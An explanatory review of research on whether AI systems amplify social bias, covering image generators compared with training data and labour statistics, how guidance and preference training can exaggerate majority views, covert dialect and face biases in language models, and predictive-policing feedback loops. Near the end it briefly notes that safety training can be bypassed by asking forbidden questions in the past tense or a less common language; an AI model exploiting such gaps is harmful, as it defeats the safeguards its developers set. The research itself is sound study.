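The models' preferences were stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. This correlation suggests that the models learned the stereotypes from that text, but it cannot show whether the models amplified them, that is, whether the preferences were stronger than the text warranted.

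*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) reports that larger models are more biased, but it does not compare the models with their training data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026) examines part of the training data for the open model OLMo 3. It finds a surplus of female words, but one too small to explain how often the model assumed that a worker was a woman.

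Nobody can yet work out what training data would produce a desired result. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, describes current attempts to make models fairer as trial and error. Yahia and colleagues showed the difficulty by comparing models trained with and without text from the discussion site Reddit. Leaving out Reddit made the models more balanced on gender in both tests they used, but on race, the stereotyping score rose in one test and fell in the other.

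## Image generators compared with their training data

A picture of a man and a picture of a woman both satisfy a request for "a photo of an engineer", so researchers can't mark an image generator's pictures right or wrong on gender as they can a classifier's labels. Instead, they ask the generator for many pictures of the same job and compare the share of women with a baseline. Most have used labour statistics as the baseline and found large gaps. A few have used the generator's training data, and their results depend heavily on which training pictures they counted.

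### Fewer women than in the workforce

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source generator. They made 100 pictures per occupation with each version, using five gender-neutral prompts such as "a photo of a surgeon". Software classified each picture as showing a man or a woman, and one of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with the software on 48. The table compares the results with American labour statistics for 2023.

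| Stable Diffusion version | Men in all pictures | Shortfall of women, all 20 occupations | Shortfall of women, 10 traditionally female occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Stable Diffusion seems to overrepresent men in general, which enlarges the skew in most male occupations and shrinks or reverses it in female ones. Exaggerated stereotypes alone cannot explain this, because they would produce too many women in traditionally female occupations, and 57.6% of the pictures of those occupations showed men. Women hold 87% of American nursing jobs but made up only 58% to 65% of the generated nurses. They made up 82% of social workers in the workforce but 22% of those in the pictures from version 2.1.

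*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found a similar gender bias in commercial products from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and others. The study generated 965 pictures from 75 prompts that described people at work without stating their gender.

| Type of occupation | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
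| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the products amplify stereotypes relative to the workforce. The evidence supports this for the male occupations, but for the female ones the difference was not statistically significant. The article is also inconsistent about the direction of that difference, since its text reports fewer men than in the workforce but its averages show more. Contreras got the workforce figures by asking four language models to look them up, so these figures are less reliable than Gupta and Brown's.

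The 13 products varied widely. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of its pictures for male occupations and 37.5% of its pictures for female occupations, which is closer to an even split than the workforce is.

### What a comparison with the workforce leaves out

A generator learns from photographs, and the photographs people publish may not match the workforce. The gap that Gupta and Brown measured therefore has two parts:

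output − workforce = (output − training data) + (training data − workforce)

Only the first bracket measures amplification, and a comparison with labour statistics alone gives only the sum of the two brackets. *How I Met Your Bias* makes this objection to earlier work on Stable Diffusion and adds that the distinction affects the remedy. Developers would need to change the training or the settings to reduce the first bracket, and the data to reduce the second.

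The difference between a generator and its training data can be partly offset by the difference between that data and the real world. Women are 16% of American engineers, according to the statistics Gupta and Brown used. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that women appear in 25% of Stable Diffusion's training pictures of engineers and 10% of its generated ones. The training share is 9 percentage points above the workforce share, and the generated share is 15 points below the training share, so the generated share is only 6 points below the workforce share. Comparing the generated pictures with the workforce therefore hides more than half of the difference between the generator and its data.

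Ambiguous job titles also complicate the comparison. American statistics list janitors (about 29% women) separately from housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% for "cleaner", but nobody knows which job the generator's pictures represent.

### Stable Diffusion and its own training pictures

Seshadri and colleagues could compare Stable Diffusion's pictures directly with its training data because the model was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. They generated 500 pictures for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts. As a baseline, they randomly selected 500 training pictures for each occupation from those with captions that mentioned it. They used software to classify gender in both sets and discarded pictures classified with less than 90% confidence.

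Their measure is how much further the output is from an even split than the training data:

amplification = |% women in output − 50| − |% women in training data − 50|

For engineers, this is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. The average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4, excluding occupations where the majority gender differed between the training data and the output.

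The captions and the prompts were different kinds of text, which weakens this evidence of amplification. About 60% of the captions stated a gender, while none of the prompts did. Caption writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. A caption that says only "mechanic" is therefore more likely to accompany a picture of a man.

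Engineers show how much this matters. The generated pictures are the same in every row below, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline for engineers | Women in the baseline | Women in the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 16% | 10% | 6 points fewer |
| All training pictures | 25% | 10% | 15 points fewer |
| Training pictures whose captions state gender | 40% | 10% | 30 points fewer |
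| Training pictures whose captions do not | 10% | 10% | none |

A prompt for "an engineer" most resembles the captions in the last row, and the generator reproduced their skew. It had also trained on many pictures of women engineers, but it mostly learned from them what to draw when a prompt specifies a woman.

Captions also differ from prompts in other ways. In training captions, "president" might refer to the president of a business association or the head of basketball operations at the Indiana Pacers. When prompted for "a president", Stable Diffusion mostly generated images of national leaders, often American ones. To account for this, the team used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt.

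| Training pictures in the baseline | Amplification, average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

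About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The rest could be chance for two of the four prompts, but not for "a portrait photo of an attorney" or "a photo of an attorney at work" and their equivalents for other jobs. Small changes in wording had large effects. For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while the "at work" prompt produced mostly women.

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the generator's tendency to amplify, because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic", and the generator drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Among captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, still small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

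Matching captions to prompts may remove too much of the amplification. The language model used to measure similarity has biases, as the team acknowledges. If it scored stereotypical captions as more similar to the prompts, the baseline would become more skewed and the measured amplification would be too low. The 4.35 points are therefore an estimate that depends on this choice of captions. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with CLIP, a separate model whose training data is not public, so nobody can fully trace the source of the remaining amplification.

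People who ask the generator for an engineer still get 10% women, whatever the baseline, so the finding matters more to a developer who wants to change that. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little, since they would mostly teach the generator what to draw when somebody asks for a woman. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people type.

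### Two other tests on the same kind of data

In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million pictures from LAION-5B, covering more than 150 occupations. The generator amplified the gender skew in 56% of the occupations, reproduced it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. According to Seshadri and colleagues, this team selected training pictures by how well they matched the prompt, not by the words in their captions. The study also did not separate out captions that state gender.

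In a larger study, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues tested how well the training data predicts the output. They used software to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. For many words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in up to 100 generated pictures. In a linear fit, the training share accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the generated share.

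Girrbach and colleagues describe results like this as predicting 60–70% of the model's gender bias. The figure measures how closely skews in the output track skews in the data, not how much of the skew the model reproduced and how much it added. If a generator doubled every distance from an even split, words with 45%, 40% and 30% women in the data would have 40%, 30% and 10% in the output. The data would predict the output perfectly, even though the generator amplified every skew. The study is strong evidence that the training data matters, but it does not measure amplification, which Girrbach and colleagues list among the possible reasons for the variation they could not predict.

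### How guidance and sampling steps change the output

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. At each step the model makes one estimate of the picture with the user's prompt and another without it. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and a technique called guidance exaggerates it:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

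Whoever runs the generator chooses *w*. Higher values make the pictures sharper and closer to the prompt, but less varied. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains that guidance concentrates the output on the most common kinds of picture and suppresses the rare ones.

In an invented example, a model has learned that three surgeons in four are men. Without a prompt, it draws men and women equally often. A picture of a man therefore fits the word "surgeon" three times as well as a picture of a woman. Guidance approximately raises that ratio to a power:

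| Power | Ratio of men to women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The trained model is the same in every row, as in the cooking example. Adjusting the guidance can move it gradually from answering in proportion to always giving the likelier answer.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Nathan Roos and colleagues tested the effect on small generators they had trained on data with a known skew. In one dataset, of handwritten digits, each digit usually appeared on its own background colour. In another, of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Stronger guidance increased the skew in the output, even though the trained model stayed the same. The output was less skewed than the training data at low guidance with few steps, and more skewed at high guidance.

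The number of steps had a similar effect. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the sampling settings. More steps produced more men, whose share ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. The share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The team did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so the test cannot show whether any of these settings amplified it.

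The team hypothesizes that taking few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures away from the most common type. Later steps would then repair the picture without always returning it to that type. As the team added steps, picture quality soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising. A developer could therefore lower that share by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality, though even the lowest share was about 95%.

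Newer generators appear to respond to guidance in the same way. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) includes images from FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 that shift towards the majority gender as guidance increases. These are individual examples, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

Earlier comparisons with training data had not examined these settings. Guidance might therefore account for some of the 4.35 points that Seshadri and colleagues could not explain, and their figure might have been different at another setting.

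### How the pictures show men and women

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examined how four image generators depict men and women when the prompt states the gender, a case where counting the men and women in the images would be uninformative. The researchers requested "a man" and "a woman" in the same occupation, starting from identical random noise, so that only the gender word differed. A second model then described each picture without mentioning gender, and the researchers compared features such as posture, gaze and activity.

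The generators tended to show men working and women posing for the camera, but only when the prompt named an occupation. The difference was larger in occupations where women are rare. Women also looked younger in better-paid jobs. The study did not compare the pictures with training data, so the generators may have amplified these patterns or reproduced them from photographs.

A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture in its first steps and adds details later. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore made the generators follow the average of the "man" and "woman" estimates during the early steps, then only the estimate for the requested gender. This removed 79% to 97% of the measured difference in posture, activity and similar features, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. The method needed no retraining and about 1.2 times as much computing.

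### Overcorrection

Developers can also change the share of women by editing what users type. For *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated 50 pictures for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them occupations. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew only men as chief executives. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew women in 78% of its pictures of chief executives, compared with 31% of American chief executives in the statistics Gupta and Brown used. It also drew women as 82% of surgeons and 73% of pilots, and favoured women for 28 of the 30 prompts.

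The skew towards women probably came from OpenAI's system, which Hammad and Sowah found, from its responses, automatically rewrote every prompt before generating a picture. In one case "A Doctor" became a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a white coat. Adding an instruction to leave the prompt alone did not stop the rewriting, so the study does not show what DALL-E 3 would have drawn from the original prompts. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot make the comparison that Seshadri and colleagues made.

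The correction was not consistent. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared DALL-E 3's pictures with Finnish labour statistics and found that they greatly overrepresented men. Women appeared in only 3.2% of the pictures for gender-balanced occupations, and in less than half of those for occupations where over 90% of Finnish workers are women. Different prompts or changes to the product between the tests might explain the conflicting results. OpenAI's later GPT Image 1 also favoured men in Contreras's test, showing them in 96% of the pictures for stereotypically male occupations and 88% of those for neutral ones. The 78% figure therefore describes one product under one set of conditions and does not show that commercial generators now generally favour women.

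Rewriting prompts can produce plainly wrong pictures when it ignores context. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after a backlash over images of Black men as Nazis. Hammad and Sowah, who see this as excessive inclusion, raise two questions that cannot be answered by measuring amplification: who should decide the right share of women in generated pictures, and whether that share should match the workforce or be 50%.

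Developers can enforce a chosen gender split while images are being generated. Friedrich and colleagues built a system that recognises an occupation in the prompt, randomly picks a gender to favour using probabilities set by the user, and steers the image toward that gender with extra guidance. When they asked for an even split, the typical share of women was within 4 percentage points of 50%. The underlying model remained skewed, so the correction works only for occupations that someone has listed.

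### What training share would give the desired output?

Changing the data looks like a more basic solution, though Stella Biderman and colleagues present it as an open problem in *Position*. Suppose a developer wants the share of women an image generator shows in its pictures of each occupation to match American labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues argue that using the same share in the training pictures is not enough, and that no existing training method produces the desired result.

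Part of the difficulty is that the right share of women in the training data depends on the guidance setting. In the surgeon example, a developer who wants 25% women in the output and expects users to apply guidance with a power of 2 needs training data with a ratio of men to women that equals 3 when squared. That is about 1.73 to 1, or 37% women. A user who turns guidance off would then get 37% women, and one who raises the power to 3 would get 16%.

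Even this calculation assumes that the developer knows how the model will respond to guidance, and that the added pictures affect what ordinary prompts produce. If the new pictures are all captioned "female surgeon", the share of women in the data could reach 37% while a request for "a surgeon" still produced mostly men. A usable rule would have to account for captions, prompts and settings together.

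## Language models trained on human preferences

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model in two stages, first on a huge collection of text and then on people's judgments of which answers are better. The second stage, called preference training, has made models much less likely to state stereotypes openly. But it can exaggerate a majority view, much as guidance does in image generators, and it has done less to reduce biases that show only in indirect tests.

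### The two stages and where a skew can enter

In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. If "she" followed "the nurse said that" 90% of the time in the text, the model would learn to give "she" a probability of about 90%. It picks up other associations in the same way. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that models given extra training on tweets by American partisans took on the biases in those tweets.

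A language model may learn a bias even from text that accurately describes it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen for social proof, the tendency to copy what other people do. The models followed reports of people's behaviour even when the behaviour clearly did not reflect their preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

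Preference training usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A human rater picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, giving higher scores to those that raters are more likely to pick.
4. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

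Preference training can skew a model if the raters are unlike the people who will use it. Raters also disagree with each other, yet a single score has to represent them all. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% in two earlier projects that used trained raters. Preference training mostly corrects the problems its designers thought to include, so a bias from the first stage of training can survive if nobody looks for it.

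### How preference training can enlarge a majority

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A. The odds in favour of A are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Xiao and colleagues start from a known solution for standard preference training, which for two answers comes to

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds that a rater prefers A)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the original model. The formula follows from the standard method, in which the reward model sets the difference between the scores of A and B to the logarithm of the raters' odds, about 0.41 in this case. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the original model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to the power (score ÷ β), and dividing the result for A by the result for B gives the formula.

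The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A when 60% of raters prefer it.

| Pull towards the original model | A started at 10% | A started at 50% | A started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

In the middle column, the model had no initial leaning. It reproduces the raters' split at β = 1 and amplifies it at lower values. At β = 0.1, for example, the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1. Amplification is measured here against the raters' choices, which are the training data of the second stage. With no pull toward the initial model, even a 51% majority for A would lead the model to give A every time.

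The other two columns show how a skew from the first stage can remain. At β = 1, a model that started out giving A 10% of the time gives it only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Because the original model leans different ways on different questions, no single value of β matches the raters on every question.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", when the model gives almost no probability to the minority's view. They cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often gave more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. Preference collapse does no harm if one answer is correct. But a restaurant chain that uses a model to predict what customers want would make a worse menu if the model turned a 60–40 split into 98–2.

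Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in practice using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared the probabilities the original model gave them. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They think length may be responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every added word. If each extra word halved it, an answer ten words longer would be about a thousand times less probable. However, a model can express the same opinion in many ways, so lopsided odds between two exact texts do not show that its opinions are equally lopsided.

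### A proposed correction

Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty for departing from the original model with a bonus for variety. The model's odds should then equal the raters' odds, whatever the original model's odds were. But the first version often produced nonsense. In one passage, Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real answers cannot score them reliably.

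The second version gives the bonus for variety only to answers that are reasonably likely under the original model, and keeps the usual pull toward the original model for the rest. It brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama answers also became more than twice as long and, despite the bonus, less varied by the usual measure.

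In these tests, the team compared the models with the reward model and did not ask new people for their preferences. They also divided the scores by β before the comparison. The results therefore show that the correction reduces the original model's influence, but not whether it undoes the exaggeration caused by a small β.

The formula is also an uncertain guide to the amount of exaggeration in real chatbots, because it describes training that reaches the best possible solution, and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues add that reward models are imperfect and that β may partly correct their scores. For instance, if the scores understate how strongly raters agree, a small β could bring the language model closer to the raters' real preferences.

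### Judging speakers by their dialect

Preference training cannot be expected to remove a bias that its data do not cover. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. They gave language models short texts in either this dialect or standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. For example, the models had to complete a sentence that began with "a person who says" followed by the text. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with standard English translations, to keep the meaning the same. Another set used unrelated tweets, which is more realistic because people who speak differently often write about different things.

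The team tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated speakers of the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In two imaginary trials, the text was the only evidence about the defendant.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
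| Sentenced to death for murder, instead of life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

A general bias against non-standard writing does not seem to explain the results, since the team also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors. Nobody should use a model to decide a trial in this way, but employers already use software to screen applicants, and if a model processed applicants' social media posts, its input would include their dialect.

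Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human preferences, with GPT-3.5, which was, to find out what that training changed. They scored the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| How the researchers asked | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Showing only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

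The improvement in the first row is large, but the change in the second could be chance. Hofmann and colleagues write that preference training widens the gap between models' open answers and their hidden associations with the dialect. It did widen, because the open answers improved while the hidden associations did not clearly get worse. They point out that common datasets for preference training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In this case, that omission from the second stage's data left a skew from the first stage in place.

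Their best-known finding is that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that researchers have recorded in people. But the human baseline came from surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives for a named racial group, whereas the models were given an unnamed person's writing. People might also have given harsher answers if researchers had shown them only the dialect. When the team named the group, as the surveys had, the answers of RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more positive than any recorded from people. The comparison helps show how old-fashioned the hidden stereotypes are, but it is weak evidence that models exaggerate human prejudice.

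### Hidden associations in models that pass direct tests

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. For instance, when a question did not contain enough information to tell which of two people had done something wrong, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

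The team then adapted a psychological test of how quickly people connect groups with ideas. Since a model's speed reveals nothing useful here, they gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" next to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is

bias = (share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

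which comes to 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A perfect stereotype would score 1, an even split 0 and a complete reversal −1.

Eight language models trained on human preferences showed bias, on average, for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The strongest results involved race. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The models showed no such bias against Asian or Hispanic names, and their bias about sexual orientation favoured gay people.

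Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, because a list of words does no harm by itself. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were to run a workshop on weddings and another on management. It was then more likely to suggest Julia for weddings and Ben for management. Across the eight models, the decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group more than half the time, though this bias was weaker than in the word test.

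The two results were related. In GPT-4, each additional point on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the model did both tasks in the same prompt, so its answers on the word test may have influenced its decisions. The bias was much smaller when the researchers asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that preference training might be one cause, because raters compare answers in pairs and this could strengthen biases in comparisons.

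Both tests used equal treatment as the baseline, meaning a score of 0 on the word test and 50% in the decisions. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the word scores directly with people's results on the psychological test, which depend on reaction times. So their experiments show that the models are biased, but not whether they are more biased than people or than the text they learned from.

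### What newer models show

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with models from 2024 and 2025. They examined whether models do better when they reason, meaning that they write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared each model with and without reasoning, except for OpenAI, where they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

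| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by more than two-thirds in the first two rows and made no significant difference in the others. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear alongside positive or negative words. Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it seems to act specifically on social stereotypes, perhaps because it lets the model apply values it learned in preference training. If so, preference training can help with hidden biases too, at least in some models. Apsel and Jones could not confirm this because the companies' training methods are private. They also caution that a lower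 score on one test may not mean fairer decisions.

Other evidence also suggests that training after the first stage helps. In the published version of the study that used partisan tweets, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only on text produced sentences that were positive about the speaker's own group and negative about others, but only some of the models with further training did.

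There has been less progress on biases that get less attention. People often judge from a face alone whether someone is competent or trustworthy, although such judgments have little or no basis in fact. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) presented models with pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had used human ratings to design the faces so that one in each pair looked more competent or trustworthy to most people. GPT-4o reliably chose the same faces as people. The same bias appeared with photographs of monkeys, and in answers to questions such as which person should become president of a university.

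Three newer models that can reason, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually showed even more of this bias, so reasoning does not reliably remove it. Lehr and colleagues conclude that developers have trained models to avoid particular prejudices, such as those about race and gender, without making them fair in general. That fits the dialect results, where preference training mainly changed the answers to direct questions about race.

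### Biases about invented groups

Some biases cannot come from a skew in the data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models choose among candidates from invented groups, and the models came to favour some groups over others. The models could not have read about these groups, and the researchers controlled the candidates' quality, so real differences could not explain the preference either.

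In an invented example, a model hires workers from two towns, and workers from both do the job well 70% of the time. The model tries one worker from each town and then hires only from the town whose worker did better. The chance that one of the first two workers succeeds and the other fails is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. In those cases, the model's choice of town is due to luck. Since it never hires from the other town again, it gets no evidence that the workers there are just as good.

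Training may still have given the model its tendency to generalise too quickly. But balancing the data on existing groups would not prevent the bias, because the group the model favours depends on what happens during the task. A developer would have to change how the model makes choices, for instance by having it keep trying people from every group.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, describe another preference that is hard to trace to the original training text. When language models chose between comparable items, they favoured those described by a language model more often than people did. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that this bias is unlikely to come from training data. The comparison with people cannot show whether they are right. Preference training is one possible source of the bias, since it teaches models to write in a style that raters like.

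### Do models amplify human bias and get worse?

In their July 2026 commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues make two broad claims: language models amplify the biases in their training data and in the people who produced it, and many of these biases grow with each new generation of models. The commentary cites eight studies for one or both claims. Besides those already described, they include studies of cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o by Lehr and others, moral decisions by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, and direct and indirect measures of bias by Yachao Zhao and colleagues.

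| Study | Cited for | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Both claims | People: surveys about a named group |
| Lehr and colleagues, on faces | Both claims | Chance, with faces built from human ratings |
| Lehr and others, on cognitive dissonance | Amplification | People |
| Cheung, Maier and Lieder | Amplification | People |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Amplification | Labour statistics, as in most work on image generators |
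| Bai and colleagues | Getting worse | Equal treatment |
| Yachao Zhao and colleagues | Getting worse | Neither: direct and indirect tests of the same models |
| Wu and colleagues | Getting worse | Equal treatment of invented groups |

None of the studies cited as evidence of amplification compares a model's bias with the bias in its training text, so at most they show that models are more biased than people on certain tasks. That still matters to anyone thinking of replacing a human decision-maker with a model.

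The claim that models are getting worse has some support, but much of the evidence concerns size, and a larger model is not necessarily a newer one. Hofmann and colleagues found more hidden prejudice in larger models than in smaller ones, and Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have stronger word associations. Hofmann and colleagues also compared two successive models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and found no significant change in hidden stereotypes. Bai and colleagues found similar biases in GPT-4o, a newer model than the eight in their main tests.

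The face study is better evidence of a worsening trend because it includes newer models. But GPT-5 is the only newer model from the same company as GPT-4o, so the study offers just one direct comparison between generations, on one kind of bias. However, the OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models did much better on the word test, and overt stereotypes about African Americans became more positive from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Some biases have probably grown while others have shrunk, and the trend depends on which test is used.

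Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that models can pass direct tests and still make biased choices, which both Bai's and Hofmann's teams demonstrated. They also suggest that preference training may itself spread bias, but this claim has less support. The arithmetic shows how such training could enlarge a majority's view, but Hofmann and colleagues found only that it left hidden stereotypes roughly unchanged.

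Biderman and colleagues see a more general weakness in correcting models late. Safety training often fails when users ask a forbidden question in the past tense or in a less common language, and further training can undo it, even on harmless data. They would rather researchers tracked a bias as it forms, so that developers can change the data before the bias sets in. For preference training, that would mean measuring the same bias in the training text, the model trained on it, the raters' choices and the finished chatbot.

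## When a model's output becomes new data: policing, hiring and retraining

A model trained once on fixed data can enlarge a skew only once, but the skew can grow repeatedly when a model's output changes the data used to train the next one. This feedback loop occurs when police record the crimes they find where software sends them, when recruiters follow a program's recommendations, and when developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. Whether the skew grows depends mostly on how people act on the output and how much of the new data the model influenced.

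### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea on Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which the AI Incident Database has reposted. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely for a while:

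predicted rate in an area = usual rate + sum over past incidents of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident)

Here θ sets how much each recorded incident adds to the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades.

In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income parts of Oakland had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas around them. Lum and Isaac estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. They estimated that drug use was roughly even across neighbourhoods and racial groups. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed extra policing at Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

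The baseline is estimated drug use, so this result does not show whether the algorithm enlarged the skew in the police records or only reproduced it. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the records. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city then widened. No officers took part, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

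PredPol told the news site Mic that it did not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crimes because the health survey gave them an independent check. She adds that reports from the public also vary between neighbourhoods. Leaving out drug crimes probably weakens the feedback loop, since police mostly find them by looking for them, but it does not make the remaining records representative.

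According to The Markup, PredPol's founders found in their own Los Angeles study that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the areas to patrol. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but Lum and Isaac note that analysts often work from the same records as the software.

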